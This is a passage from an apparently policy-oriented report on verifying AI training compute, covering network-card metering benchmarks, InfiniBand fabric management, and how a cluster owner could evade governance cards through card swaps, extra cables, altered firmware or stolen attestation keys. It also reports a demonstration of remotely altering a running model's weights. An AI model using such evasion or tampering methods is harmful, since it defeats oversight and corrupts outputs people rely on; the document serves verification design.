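A card's workload depends on the number of packets as well as the number of bytes. The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes, and the start marker before it and the gap after it take up another 20. Each of these frames therefore uses 672 bits, so a 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry about 595 million of them per second.

| Type of packet | Bytes of link time | Packets per second at 400 gigabits | Packets per second at 800 gigabits |
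|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest frame | 84 | 595 million | 1.19 billion |
| RDMA packet with 4,096 bytes of data | 4,178 | 12 million | 24 million |
| Frame with 9,000 bytes of data | 9,038 | 5.5 million | 11 million |

Training traffic consists mostly of large packets. In the example of a 70-billion-parameter model, where a GPU sends 35 gigabytes per training step, its card sends about 8.5 million RDMA packets in that step. Small packets also matter, because acknowledgements are short and an owner could flood a meter with tiny frames.

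### Why fixed circuits are faster than processor cores

A circuit counts a packet by reading a few fixed positions in the header and adding to a counter. The work is the same however long the payload is, and the packet never leaves its normal path. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* that the built-in switch of a BlueField-3 runs at 400 gigabits per second but can only match, meter and count. Any program that has to update its own data for each packet must run on one of the card's two sets of cores.

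The smaller cores sit on the packet path. They can access memory at about 200 gigabits per second when their data fits in a 1.5-megabyte cache, but at only 8 gigabits per second when it doesn't. The 16 Arm cores are off the path but have much faster memory, which Chang and colleagues measured at 610 gigabits per second.

The Arm cores also have very little time for each byte. Sixteen cores at 2.13 gigahertz together provide about 34 billion clock cycles per second, while a 400-gigabit link delivers 50 billion bytes. That leaves 0.7 cycles per byte, or 57 cycles for each of the smallest frames.

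Chang and colleagues therefore recommend "sifting", in which the card's fixed circuits check every packet and pass only a small share to its small cores. Their example is a detector for attacks that flood a server with traffic. The small cores could handle at most 25% of the packets on a full link, or 1% if their data overflowed the cache. These figures come from a simple model of the card, not from a working detector.

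### Counting and filtering

A BlueField-3 can filter packets at full speed by address, port number or VLAN tag (a label that separates networks), according to *Employ SmartNICs' Data Path Accelerators for Ordered Key-Value Stores* (2026). Each filtering rule can also count the packets and bytes that match it. An operator could give a verifier a traffic record by installing one rule for each peer and reading the counters at intervals, without any program examining individual packets.

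In *XenoFlow*, Schrötter, Heimbrodt and Schnor (2025) measured how fast a BlueField-3 with two 100-gigabit ports applies such rules. Their two rules divided incoming requests between two servers by rewriting an address in each packet. The card handled at most 96.7 million small packets per second, about 65% of the number a 100-gigabit link can carry, and dropped the rest. With payloads above 1,024 bytes, it handled just under 100 gigabits per second.

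NVIDIA advertises line-rate processing at 400 gigabits per second, so the result for small packets is disappointing. Schrötter and colleagues believe that the 400-gigabit version has the same packet-processing circuits. If it also has the same limit, it could keep up with a full link as long as packets averaged more than about 540 bytes. RDMA packets with 4,096 bytes of data would use only about an eighth of its packet-processing capacity, so the small-packet result matters much less for training.

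The overloaded card dropped the excess packets instead of forwarding them uncounted. An owner who flooded such a card with tiny frames would therefore mainly slow down its own cluster.

The test also showed that a wrong setting can easily ruin performance. At first the card forwarded only about 100,000 packets per second because its virtual switch was sending them through an Arm core. Schrötter and colleagues had to add a rule by hand to keep the traffic on the fast path.

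The Arm cores can do some filtering themselves. Haryachyy (2026), in *Packet Filtering with VPP on BlueField-3 Arm Cores and 100G NICs*, ran an open-source packet-processing program on them, with traffic from a separate machine. On a 100-gigabit port, the cores filtered frames of 256 bytes or larger at full speed. With 64-byte frames, they reached 59 million frames per second, 41% of full speed. A 400-gigabit link carries only 12 million large RDMA packets per second, so the cores could probably handle that packet rate. But they would also have to move far more data per second, which Haryachyy did not test.

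Deri and Cardigliano, in *Line-Rate Cybersecurity*, tested connection tracking for ntop, a company that makes network-monitoring software. Their program keeps a table with an entry for each connection. A BlueField-3 forwarded packets from known connections at up to 100 gigabits per second without losing any. But its Arm cores could add only 1.3 to 1.5 million entries per second for new connections, compared with 2.7 million when the program ran on the host's processor.

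Deri and Cardigliano tested tables of up to 2 million connections on the BlueField-3. An FPGA-based Napatech card had room for about 140 million. These limits matter for internet traffic, but much less for training, where the peers rarely change.

### Encryption

Encryption has to process every byte, but it suits fixed circuits. AES-GCM, the standard Petrie and Aarne chose for encrypted clusters, lets a chip encrypt many blocks at the same time. NVIDIA claims BlueField-3 can run AES-GCM at 400 gigabits per second as packets pass through.

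Independent evidence for that speed is scarce. In *RoCE BALBOA*, Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2026) tried to test BlueField-3's acceleration of IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic. They could not build the modified software that NVIDIA's documentation calls for, and when they asked questions on its developer forum, they were only referred to paid support. They also found no documented way to encrypt each RDMA connection separately. The circuits may still reach that speed, but a governance scheme would need someone to measure them with RDMA traffic.

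Heer and colleagues had more success with a card they built around an FPGA. It exchanges RDMA traffic with commercial cards through ordinary switches at 100 gigabits per second. Adding encryption left the speed unchanged and delayed the data by 44 nanoseconds. A 16-core server processor doing the same encryption in software could fill only a small fraction of the link. However, the card's form of AES hides data without authenticating it, so an encrypted cluster would need additional circuits for authentication.

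Well-tuned software on a newer server can do much better. Intel reports up to 1.89 terabits per second of IPsec traffic, counting both directions, on its fourth-generation Xeon processors, though it had optimised the system for this purpose.

### Amodo's hashing benchmark

The most direct evidence on hashing comes from Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, which describes the company's 2026 attempt to hash every frame on a 400-gigabit link with off-the-shelf equipment.

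The hashes in a log must be long enough that two different frames almost never produce the same one. With 64-bit hashes, the first collision would come after about 5.4 billion frames on average, or nine seconds at the highest frame rate. Amodo therefore required at least 128 bits, which would raise the average time to over 1,000 years. It tested BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash that anyone can compute, and versions of SipHash and AES-GMAC, which both require a secret key.

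The first three tests hashed data that was already in memory.

| Hardware | Result |
|---|---|
| AMD server processor with 32 cores | All algorithms except BLAKE3 reached 400 gigabits per second at every size. BLAKE3 did so only above about 4 kibibytes |
| BlueField-3's 16 Arm cores | No algorithm reached 400 gigabits per second |
| BlueField-3's AES-GCM engine | About 162 gigabits per second at every size |

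The AES-GCM engine is a dedicated circuit, but it is outside the packet path. It reads a frame from the card's memory, computes the hash, and writes the whole frame back with the hash attached, because it normally returns a complete message. Amodo attributes the 162-gigabit ceiling to these two memory transfers per frame.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Two crossings at 162 gigabits per second add up to 324, about half the read speed Chang and colleagues measured for the Arm cores. The engine may be able to use only part of the memory's bandwidth. In live use, the network port would also have to write each frame into the same memory first, so the limit could be below 162 gigabits per second.

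Amodo then tested with live traffic. A second machine generated the frames, and a BlueField-3 in NIC mode passed them to the server with the 32-core processor, which hashed their payloads.

| Frame size | Algorithms that kept up with the incoming traffic |
|---|---|
| 64 or 128 bytes | None |
| 512 bytes | None, though by a smaller margin |
| 1,500 bytes | SipHash with 48 threads, AES-GMAC with 63 |
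| 4,096 bytes | AES-GMAC with 16 threads, SipHash with 32 |
| 9,000 bytes | All, including BLAKE3 |

With 4,096-byte frames, the size most relevant to training, a server processor can hash a full 400-gigabit link in one direction with cores to spare. But the server would receive copies from a tap, so an owner could try to create gaps in the log by mixing in many small frames.

Training traffic may also be harder to divide among the cores. A network card usually assigns each packet to a core based on the packet's addresses, so Amodo's generator varied the source address from packet to packet. Training uses a few heavy connections between the same machines, so the card might send most of that data to a few cores. Amodo lists this as a question for further work.

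SipHash and AES-GMAC protect the log only if the owner doesn't know the key. But Cankaya and colleagues' gateway design requires the owner to recompute the hashes to check that the device isn't leaking data, and the owner can't do that without the key. BLAKE3 avoids this problem, but it was the slowest algorithm and didn't keep up at 4,096 bytes.

Cost and space are further obstacles. Amodo's approach would put roughly one two-rack-unit server on every monitored link. Amodo doubts this would be acceptable in a scheme with more than 10,000 links and expects some schemes to need FPGAs or purpose-built chips.

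### Why built-in encryption does not produce a log

The cards' fast encryption circuits already do something similar. For each packet, they use AES-GCM to compute a short authentication tag that depends on all the packet's data. The tag is effectively a keyed hash, and the receiving card checks it at full speed.

A BlueField-3, however, gives software only the pass-or-fail result of the check. For software to get the tag itself, the card would have to copy the whole packet into memory, which would bring back the bottleneck that limited Amodo's test.

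The tags would also be awkward to use as evidence. IPsec includes a packet's sequence number in the calculation, so two packets with identical contents have different tags. If an owner later repeated a computation to prove what a cluster had done, the tags could differ even if the data were the same. Storing the sequence numbers and keys with the data would not help as long as the card discards the tags.

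BlueField-2, the previous generation, has a separate hashing engine but supports only 200-gigabit networking. NVIDIA left the engine out of BlueField-3. Adding a faster engine, or writing each tag to a log without the packet, would require new hardware.

### What FPGAs and sampling change

An FPGA can send data through custom circuits as it arrives, without storing it in memory first. Three research cards handle real RDMA traffic this way, though at lower speeds than the newest AI clusters use.

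| Card | Highest speed tested | Work on each packet or message | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025), in *TNIC* | 100-gigabit ports | Adds a keyed hash and a sequence number | 11 microseconds for 128-byte messages, about 380 for 32 kilobytes |
| Heer and colleagues | 100 gigabits per second | Encrypts data, or inspects payloads | 44 nanoseconds for encryption, none for inspection |
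| Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues (2026), in *SCENIC* | 200 gigabits per second | Tracks connections and limits their speed | No separate figure for this task |

The most impressive result is a small neural network in the FPGA that inspects incoming payloads for hidden programs. It caught 97.8% of them when they filled the payload. It runs in parallel with the normal packet processing, so it doesn't slow the traffic. This makes it more plausible that an FPGA could also hash every payload at that speed.

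Giantsidi and colleagues hashed every message, but their card took 3 to 20 times as long to deliver a message as the same type of card without hashing. The delay grows with the length of the message because the hash they used processes blocks one after another. The receiver also can't use the data until its own card has verified the hash.

A metering card could avoid this delay by hashing a copy of each packet while forwarding the original, but it would still need many hashing circuits. A simple circuit for SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, takes about 64 clock cycles to process a 64-byte block. At 250 megahertz, that is 2 gigabits per second, so a 400-gigabit link would need about 200 circuits, each working on a different packet. A large FPGA may have room for them, but Amodo had not yet tested one.

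Ramhorst and colleagues also show how a card could divide the work between FPGA circuits and processor cores. At 200 gigabits per second, a full-size RDMA packet arrives every 167 nanoseconds, which they consider too little time for the cores to decide on each packet. The FPGA circuits therefore track the connections, and the Arm cores periodically read the totals and set the policy. A governance card could divide metering the same way. The researchers' next target is 400 gigabits per second.

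Existing DPUs could hash a sample of the traffic. If a BlueField-3 hashed one packet in 100, it would process 4 gigabits per second from a full 400-gigabit link, about 2.5% of the throughput its AES-GCM engine reached. The fixed circuits could still count every packet, so the verifier would know how much traffic the sample represented. The choice of packets would have to be unpredictable to the owner, and even a good sample could miss a small forbidden transfer.

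*TurboRetry* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this selective approach. It used a BlueField-3 to check the short messages that open a connection, and the card's AES-GCM engine did the cryptography. The card withstood 3 million attack packets per second without loss, and throughput was 10 to 20 times that of software on the host. The engine is evidently useful when it receives small pieces of data instead of the whole stream.

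### BlueField-4 and 800-gigabit links

There appear to be no independent measurements of these tasks on BlueField-4, or on any card at 800 gigabits per second or more. NVIDIA's specifications list AES-GCM acceleration for the encryption standards IPsec, TLS and PSP, but this is not a test result.

Amodo suggests that a DPU with 32 to 64 cores might be able to hash a 400-gigabit link. BlueField-4 has 64 cores, which Converge Digest identifies as Arm's Neoverse V2, a server design. At their reported 1.7 gigahertz, together they would have about 2.2 clock cycles per byte at 400 gigabits per second and 1.1 at 800. In Amodo's live test with 4,096-byte frames, AES-GMAC kept up using 16 threads at up to 3.8 gigahertz, or about 1.2 cycles per byte.

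By this rough comparison, BlueField-4 could probably hash 400 gigabits per second but would be at its limit at 800, with no cores left for other work. Memory bandwidth would also be tight, because writing and then reading 800 gigabits per second takes 200 of the 275 gigabytes per second that ServeTheHome reports for the card. Hashing that much traffic in each direction would exceed the card's bandwidth.

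Even a good result would not settle the question for GPU traffic, which bypasses the BlueField-4 in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin design. Hashing every payload in that traffic would need different hardware on the GPU network.

### A test with real training traffic

None of these tests measured a training job. They used generated frames, DNS requests or simple transfers between a few machines, so they can't show how much a monitoring card would slow training.

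Even a small delay could add up. In a ring of 1,000 servers, averaging the gradients takes 1,998 rounds. The card that Schrötter and colleagues tested added 5.2 microseconds to each request. The same delay in every round would add about 10 milliseconds, which is negligible in a 10-second training step. But if the software divided the gradients into 100 parts and averaged them one after another, the total would be about one second, or 10% of the step. Rules on a card that already carries the traffic should add less delay than the extra card in that test, but nobody has published the figure.

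A useful benchmark would train the same model on the same servers several times, first with 400-gigabit cards and then with 800-gigabit ones. The first run would have no monitoring, and later runs would add packet counting, address filtering, encryption and sampled hashing, one at a time. The testers would record the slowest training steps as well as the average, since one slow card can delay the whole job. They should include a mixture-of-experts model, because the GPUs training it exchange data many times within each step.

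The testers would check the counts by comparing the totals from the sending card, the receiving card and the switch ports between them. Any difference should match the packets the switches recorded as lost. The testers would then try to break the meter by flooding it with 64-byte frames and restarting a card during a run.

For each task, the results would be the share of packets missing from the record and the slowdown of the training step. If the card counted every packet and slowed training by 1%, a 100-day run would take one more day, which many owners might tolerate. A 10% slowdown would add ten days and give even an honest owner a good reason to refuse.

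## Network cards compared with switches and fabric managers

A verifier could also put its controls in the switches that connect the servers. Every packet between two servers normally passes through at least one switch, and a cluster has far fewer switches than cards. On an InfiniBand network, one program called the subnet manager configures all the switches and cards, so the verifier might need to control only that program.

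### How the subnet manager works

On an InfiniBand network, a card can't exchange ordinary data until the subnet manager has configured it. NVIDIA's security guide for InfiniBand describes the manager's work:

1. The manager sends management packets through the network to find every switch and card and the cables between them. Each device replies with its type and a 64-bit ID.
2. It gives each device a short local address.
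3. It works out paths between the devices and writes routes into the switches' tables.
4. It loads each card with a list of the partitions the card belongs to. It can load the same list into the switch port at the other end of the card's cable.
5. It repeats the search at intervals to find changes, such as a restarted server.

A partition is a group of machines that may communicate. Each data packet carries a 16-bit partition key, in which 15 bits identify the partition and one bit shows whether the sender is a full or a limited member. The receiving card accepts the packet only if both machines belong to that partition and at least one is a full member. If server A is a full member and B and C are limited members, A can exchange data with both, but B and C can't exchange data with each other.

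Software on the host can only choose partition keys from the list on its card. If the operator turns on enforcement in the switches, the switch port also drops packets whose key doesn't match. InfiniBand clusters therefore don't need a new governance card to restrict which machines communicate.

### Who runs it, and what protects its keys

The operator runs the fabric manager. In NVIDIA's designs, the manager runs on dedicated servers with Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) software, and these servers connect directly to the switches of the GPU network. Some switches can also run a manager. Only one manager is active at a time, but others can stand by to replace it.

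Each device has a management key and ignores configuration commands that don't include it. The hardware makes this check, so even a tenant with full control of a host can't change the partitions. But NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* explains that the keys work like passwords and don't encrypt anything. They travel in the management packets, so anyone who copied the traffic on the right cable could read them. NVIDIA recommends changing them every 24 hours.

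The keys offer little protection against the owner. The manager generates them from a number in its own configuration, and NVIDIA's *ibdiagnet InfiniBand Fabric Diagnostic Tool User Manual v2.9.0* gives the folder where the manager usually stores them. An administrator of the machine running the manager can read the keys, replace them or turn the protection off. The owner could therefore change the partitions after an inspection, just as it could change the rules on a BlueField card.

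An inspectorate could run the manager instead, but the owner could unplug it and replace it with another. InfiniBand allows this so that a network can recover when its manager crashes. A device that receives a command with the wrong key reports it to the manager and waits. If no answer comes within the lease period, 60 seconds by default, the key stops protecting the device and another manager can take over. The InfiniBand standard also lets an operator set an unlimited lease by entering zero. But according to NVIDIA's UFM manual, the software changes zero back to 60 seconds if each port has its own key, as NVIDIA recommends. The inspectorate would notice that it had lost contact with the network, but the owner could take control in about a minute.

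The fabric manager would be more useful to an inspector as a source of evidence about the wiring. It can compare the network with a file that lists which device belongs at the other end of each switch port, and leave unconfigured anything that doesn't match. An inspector could approve the file and later ask for any differences between it and the network.

This check relies on the IDs that devices report. NVIDIA's article calls faking them "nearly impossible", but its security guide warns that an untrusted card could do it. An inspector could use the file to catch a tenant's card that claimed another card's ID, because the ID would appear at the wrong port. But the file would not show that an owner had replaced a card and given the new one the old ID, so the inspector would also need the signed identities that recent ConnectX cards can provide.

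### Ethernet spreads the same work around

Ethernet has no equivalent of the subnet manager. Switches exchange lists of the addresses they can reach, and each one works out its own routes. Operators separate groups of machines by wrapping packets in an outer header that carries a network number. In NVIDIA's design for clusters of B300 GPUs, the leaf switches, which connect directly to the servers, add this header to management traffic. In its newer Rubin design, the BlueField-4 cards take over part of that work for storage and management traffic.

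Most operators of large networks use a controller to keep the switches consistent. Cisco's Nexus Dashboard, for example, configures them from templates and checks them for faults. But administrators can usually also log in to a switch and change it directly, so an inspector would have to check the switches as well as the controller. NVIDIA argues that InfiniBand's central control prevents inconsistent policies and mistakes, but that control also lets a dishonest owner change the whole network from one place.

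In Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for AI clusters, packets carry a job ID that the receiving card uses to decide whether the sender may deliver data. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) points out that a trusted party has to assign these IDs. In a governance scheme, that central party could be someone other than the owner, but the cards would still have to enforce the IDs.

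### Counting the devices

An example cluster has 16,384 GPUs, one single-port network card per GPU, and 64-port switches. To let any two GPUs communicate at full speed, each leaf and spine switch uses half its ports for links towards the servers and half for links to the next layer.

| Layer | Calculation | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf, next to the servers | 16,384 cards ÷ 32 ports | 512 |
| Spine | 16,384 links from the leaves ÷ 32 ports | 512 |
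| Core | 16,384 links from the spines ÷ 64 ports | 256 |

The total of 1,280 switches matches the count in NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for a cluster of this size. Such a cluster also needs 49,152 cables. There are almost 13 cards for every switch. A verifier could govern even fewer devices by covering only the 512 leaf switches, because every packet enters the network through one of them. Each leaf switch connects to 32 cards.

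Newer hardware changes these numbers. Broadcom (2026) lists a switch chip that carries 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 128 ports at 800 gigabits. With 128-port switches, the cluster would need 640 switches, including 256 leaves. But each GPU in a Vera Rubin rack has two network cards, which doubles the number of cards and the switch ports they need. With Astra, about 4,100 DPUs would set the rules for those 32,768 cards, so there would still be many more DPUs than leaf switches.

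| | Network cards | Leaf switches | Subnet manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices in the 64-port example | 16,384 | 512 | One active, plus standbys |
| View of each GPU | Its network traffic before encryption, and possibly its memory | The packets from its card, after any encryption | The wiring and the counters on each port |
| Blocking | By connection, or by withholding a key | By port, address or partition | By changing the rules on cards and switches |
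| Encryption | From sender to receiver | One link at a time | None |
| Replacement | Open one server | Reconnect up to 64 cables | Switch to a standby |
| Effect of one failure | One GPU loses its link | 32 GPUs lose their links | Existing routes keep working, but nobody can change them |

The difference in the last row matters less for a training run that uses the whole cluster, since losing one GPU can stop it anyway. A wrong command from the manager is more dangerous than a crash, because it could disconnect every server at once.

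Leaf switches can observe enough traffic for basic metering. Huawei Cloud's traffic classifier, for example, used records exported by switches. Switches are also well suited to capping bandwidth around a group of servers, because the links leaving the group end on only a few switches.

### Switches that add up gradients

Some switches also do part of the training calculation. With NVIDIA's SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol), GPUs send their gradients to the leaf switch, which adds them up and passes a single total to the next layer. The top switch completes the sum and sends it back down, so each GPU sends its gradients only once.

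According to NVIDIA, SHARP doubled the speed of the all-reduce in a 2021 benchmark and raised training performance for BERT, an early language model, by 17%. If a larger model benefited equally, a run that takes 100 days with SHARP would take 117 days without it. That is one vendor's result on an old model, and the benefit could be smaller where GPUs keep calculating while they exchange gradients.

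SHARP conflicts with encryption by the cards because the switch must read the numbers to add them, and it needs a key to produce a valid authentication tag for the total. SHARP also complicates logging, because the total that a GPU receives differs from everything the GPUs sent. A verifier couldn't match hashes taken at the two ends and would have to repeat the addition.

The older encryption standard MACsec would let switches add up the data passing through them, because it protects each link separately and every switch decrypts the data. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* contrasts MACsec with Ultra Ethernet's optional encryption, which protects data from one network card to another. Ultra Ethernet's encryption adds 28 to 32 bytes to each packet, or less than 1% of a packet with 4,096 bytes of data. Switches can't read the encrypted data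 or alter it unnoticed, so they can't add it up.

In *HEAR*, Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler (2023) consider giving switches the encryption keys. Networks often choose routes dynamically, so every switch that might handle the data would need the keys, and decryption would add delay. In the paper's example, both sides would have to trust up to 1,280 switches in addition to the 16,384 cards. The switches could instead do the work in protected, attested areas of their processors, but Chrapek and colleagues expect that this would make it difficult to reach full speed.

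Their own solution lets a switch add numbers without reading them. Suppose GPU A wants to send 5 and GPU B wants to send 7, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of any result. A adds a secret 61 and sends 66. B adds a secret 82 and sends 89. The switch adds these and gets 155, which it shortens to 55. The receivers know that the secrets add up to 143, or 43 after shortening, so they subtract 43 and get 12.

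The system reached about 80% of the network's normal throughput. It is lossless for integers, but gradients are usually floating-point numbers, for which the user has to trade precision and message size against secrecy. Chrapek and colleagues treat network cards as untrusted and encrypt on the host, so a governance card would receive only encrypted numbers unless it did the encryption itself.

*Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019) suggests leaving training traffic unencrypted because the gain in speed is so large. An owner who trusts everyone in the building might agree, but leaving traffic unencrypted would remove the barrier that keeps undeclared servers out of Petrie and Aarne's encrypted clusters.

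### What vendors report about security in switches

Cisco sells "smart switches" with built-in security processors, but has started moving its firewall from the switch to the server. In a presentation summarised by Tech Field Day, Cisco's Javed Asghar said the switches suit lower-capacity systems but face strict limits at the 400 and 800 gigabits per second of servers like NVIDIA's Blackwell machines. For those servers, Cisco runs the firewall on a BlueField card in each one.

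This is a vendor's account of its own products, and the summary gives no measurements, but it is plausible. A Cisco switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second can carry 51.2 terabits per second, as much as 128 DPUs at 400 gigabits per second each. Putting the firewall in the servers divides the work of filtering this traffic among many processors.

The claim is about firewalls that track every connection on the front-end network, not simpler jobs such as counting bytes or checking a partition key, which a switch's main chip can do as it forwards packets. A verifier who needed only those simpler jobs would have no reason to move the work into the server, as Cisco does.

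Cisco also says its BlueField version can export a record of every packet without sampling. That would be very useful for metering, but this claim too needs independent testing. Adapting the software to each maker's hardware adds 20% to 40% to the development work, according to Asghar, so a scheme that used both cards and switches would have to plan for two versions of its code.

### Cables that avoid the switches

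An owner can connect two servers with a cable and no switch. Ethernet cards can then communicate without a controller, and so can several servers joined by a cheap unmanaged switch. InfiniBand cards still need a subnet manager, but the owner can run one on either server.

If the owner moves a cable from an official switch to make this connection, the switch loses a link and the inspector may notice. If the owner instead adds a new card and cable, the official network doesn't change. Neither the leaf switches nor the fabric manager would have any record of the traffic.

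A governance card does better in the first case because its rules and keys still apply whatever its cable is connected to, but it does no better in the second because the data leaves through a different card.

### Dividing the work, and testing the division

Leaf switches are better for metering traffic between servers and keeping large groups of servers apart, because there are far fewer switches than cards. Cards are better for encryption and for proving which machines belong to a cluster, because they hold the keys and sit next to the GPUs. The fabric manager's map of the network would help an inspector check both the switches and the cards, as long as the inspector also compared the map with the physical cabling.

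Using cards and switches together would make cheating harder, because an owner would have to falsify matching records on both. The benefit is greatest on Ethernet, where the cards and switches can come from different companies. On InfiniBand, NVIDIA makes nearly all of both, so a single stolen signing key or hidden flaw could affect both sets of records.

A trial could build on IETF's *AI Fabric Bench* (2026), a draft set of vendor-independent tests for AI training networks that use RDMA over Ethernet or Ultra Ethernet. The testers would split a cluster into two groups and block traffic between them with rules on the cards, then on the leaf switches, then on both. They would run the same training job each time and record how long it took, how many forbidden packets got through and how far the byte counts differed. InfiniBand would need a separate test, with SHARP on and off, to measure what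 an owner gives up by encrypting.

Three teams would then try to connect the groups. The first would have full control of the hosts, the second would also administer the switches and the fabric manager, and the third could move cables. If the first team failed and the second succeeded within minutes, the rules would be good enough for a cloud company but not for an inspector.

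## Whether a card can bind the owner who installs it

In a governance scheme, a network card would have to restrain the company that bought it, and that company can remove the card, replace it or run a cable around it. Protections like Nitro's are weak evidence that a card can do this, because they guard against tenants who never touch the card.

### What the owner could do

An owner has five broad options, and some of them need only a technician and a spare part.

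| Owner's option | What the approved card's attestation would show | What a verifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the card | Nothing unusual, if the old card still answers from somewhere else | Proof that each card is in its assigned server |
| Add another network path | Nothing unusual | An account of every slot, port and cable |
| Change the operating mode | A different mode, if the signed report includes it | A lock the owner can't open, or a record of changes the owner can't erase |
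| Run altered firmware | A different hash, unless the altered code can fake it | Prompt security fixes, and a rule against outdated cards |
| Attack the hardware | Nothing unusual, if the owner has extracted the signing key | Seals, laboratory checks and a way to cancel a card's certificate |

Replacing a network card is fairly easy. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker can separate add-on hardware from an accelerator more easily than hardware built into the chip. A verifier who regularly requested a signed response from every listed card would notice if one failed to respond. But card failures are common in large clusters, so the owner could claim that a removed card had failed. The verifier would therefore have to collect each old card and register its replacement before the replacement carried any traffic.

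An extra path is harder to notice because the approved cards still run approved firmware and pass every check. A change of mode can also go unnoticed if the owner reverses it before the next check, as a BlueField card's administrator could do with Zero Trust mode.

Altered firmware should fail secure boot, unless the owner finds a flaw in it or has the vendor's signing key. The verifier can also check the firmware's hash, but this works only if the card computes the hash in a part that the altered code can't reach.

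A hardware attack could defeat attestation altogether. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out that anyone who extracts a device's private attestation key can forge its attestations, while secure boot needs no secret on the device.

### What a genuine attestation leaves open

Suppose a verifier's inventory lists card 17 in server A. The verifier sends server A a random number and gets back a reply with card 17's valid signature. If nobody has stolen the card's key, this proves that card 17 exists and that server A could reach it. The card could still be in another building, with server A relaying the messages.

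Confidential computing, which protects data from the operator's software during processing, has the same problem. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Proof of Cloud* that its attestations certify what code is running but not where. They propose combining the processor's attestation with evidence from a separate security chip whose certificate the cloud company issues.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler remedy. The organisation that manages a group of machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique ID, and a verifier checks that the ID in the attestation matches one of those certificates. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel processors. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the processor's maker. An inspectorate could keep a register of network cards in the same way.

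Both remedies assume that the building's operator is honest. Rezabek and colleagues expect a cloud company to protect its reputation, and Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the operator's machines. A governance scheme can't assume this, because the operator is the suspect. The inspectorate would have to sign the register itself after confirming that each card is in its server. Even then, a valid answer from the card a month later wouldn't prove that it was still there.

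Measuring the response time wouldn't help much. A signal can travel through 100 kilometres of fibre and back in a millisecond, so if the card's signing time is uncertain by that much, a card in another city could answer in time.

Proving that the card is in the right server wouldn't prove that the server's traffic goes through it. If a server has eight approved cards on the GPU network and the owner adds a ninth, all eight can pass every check while the gradients leave through the ninth.

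### Attacks on DPUs

The most direct evidence about DPUs comes from *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, by Lyakhov and Michael of the security company Eclypsium. They exploited a flaw to bypass one stage of secure boot on a BlueField-3 and build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that takes hold while a device starts up. They then showed that an attacker could use the card to attack the host's memory.

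NVIDIA's documentation says that there should be no way to bypass the card's root of trust with changes made while the card is running. Lyakhov and Michael's bypass of UEFI secure boot may be compatible with that claim. NVIDIA is describing a chain of checks that begins with a key hash in the chip's fuses, and UEFI secure boot is a later stage that normally checks the software that loads the operating system. An owner who controlled that later stage could still alter a metering program on the card's Arm cores, even if the first checks were sound.

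The summary doesn't specify what access an attacker needs or whether attestation would reveal the bootkit, and both matter for governance. A verifier could reject the card if its signed measurements exposed the altered software, but otherwise the owner could falsify the meter and still pass attestation. The attack on the host also gives an honest owner reason to worry about installing a card that an outsider controls.

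A September 2025 NVIDIA security bulletin disclosed a flaw in the management interface of its BlueField cards that could let an attacker with local access change a card's configuration without proper authorisation. A verifier would have to insist on updates for flaws like this and be suspicious of records from any card that hadn't received them.

### Attacks on other processors

Researchers have published stronger physical attacks on servers' main processors. Two from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, extract secrets from confidential computing systems. Both require physical access to the server. Rezabek and colleagues say such attacks cost under $1,000 and note that Intel and AMD consider them outside what their products are meant to resist.

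*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of confidential computing, explains that the design treats the cloud company's software as untrusted but relies on the company to safeguard the physical machine. That suits a customer who fears a hacker or a dishonest administrator, but not an inspector, who has to distrust the company with both the software and the machine.

Some attacks don't require opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the root attestation secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. An attacker with that secret could make a vulnerable machine appear fully updated.

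These results show that a large vendor's attestation keys can be vulnerable to someone with modest equipment, or with none. They concern server processors, and none shows that the same attack works on a DPU. Still, a governance scheme shouldn't assume that a DPU's keys are safer until someone has tried to extract them.

Server management controllers also have a poor security record. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in the controllers' firmware and developed nine working exploits.

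The best-known demonstration of 2026 concerned AI servers more broadly. On 29 October Eclypsium published an attack developed with NVIDIA as a partner, according to its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). The researchers remotely changed the weights of a running model. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and isn't limited to NVIDIA's hardware. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. NVIDIA replied that strong memory protections block this kind of attack.

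*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists firmware, management processors and input/output devices among the possible attack routes, but identifies the host as the easiest target. The demonstration therefore does not show that a DPU failed. It is relevant to cards because of what Eclypsium, quoted in *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026), calls an "integrity gap". The usual checks examine a model before it loads, but an attacker can change it afterwards. A card that measures its firmware only at start-up has the same weakness.

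### Seals, inspections and inventories

Supporters of governance cards reply that a verifier would combine the card with other safeguards, mainly an enclosure that shows when someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne describe one with a conductive mesh in its wall. The device inside calculates its signing key from the mesh's electrical properties. Opening the enclosure damages the mesh, so the device can no longer produce valid signatures. A real product would probably need active sensors too, because calculating the key might take seconds and some attacks are faster.

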